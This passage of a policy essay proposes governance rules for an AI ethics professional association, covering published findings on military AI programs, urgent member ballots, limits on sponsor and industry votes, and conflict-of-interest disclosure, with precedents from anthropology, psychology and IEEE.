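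The association could also publish findings on named programs, as the anthropologists did with the Human Terrain System. This requires evidence about the program but no trial of any member. The association could report which limits a contract contains, whether the developer can check them, and which parts remain secret. Publishing findings about individuals is much harder. The American Sociological Association still hears complaints against members but keeps even its final decisions confidential. Communications of the ACM described a draft policy that would have disclosed more about violations than professional societies normally do.

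The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI should decide how to hold an urgent vote before it needs one. It never held the poll it had promised in February. A rule could require a ballot within 48 hours if, say, 5 percent of members ask for one.

Sponsors will want a say in all of this, and some have knowledge the association needs, but the psychologists' task force showed the danger of giving them a majority. In AI the companies are sponsors too, and Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of military AI in which they have a financial stake. Even engineers' associations may be vulnerable. In ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, a former participant in IEEE's ethics committees gives his personal view that members from management were to blame for IEEE's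 retreat in the 1990s.

Excluding everyone who works for an AI company or a government would leave few people who understand the work. The association could let these employees give evidence and hold up to a third of the votes on any committee that writes rules about their employers. Every committee member should disclose jobs, grants and close relatives' jobs. The association should publish drafts for comment and let its members vote on the final text. Whoever drafts the rules should agree not to take money from the agencies covered by the rules for a few years, which would have ruled out Stephen Behnke's contract with the Pentagon.
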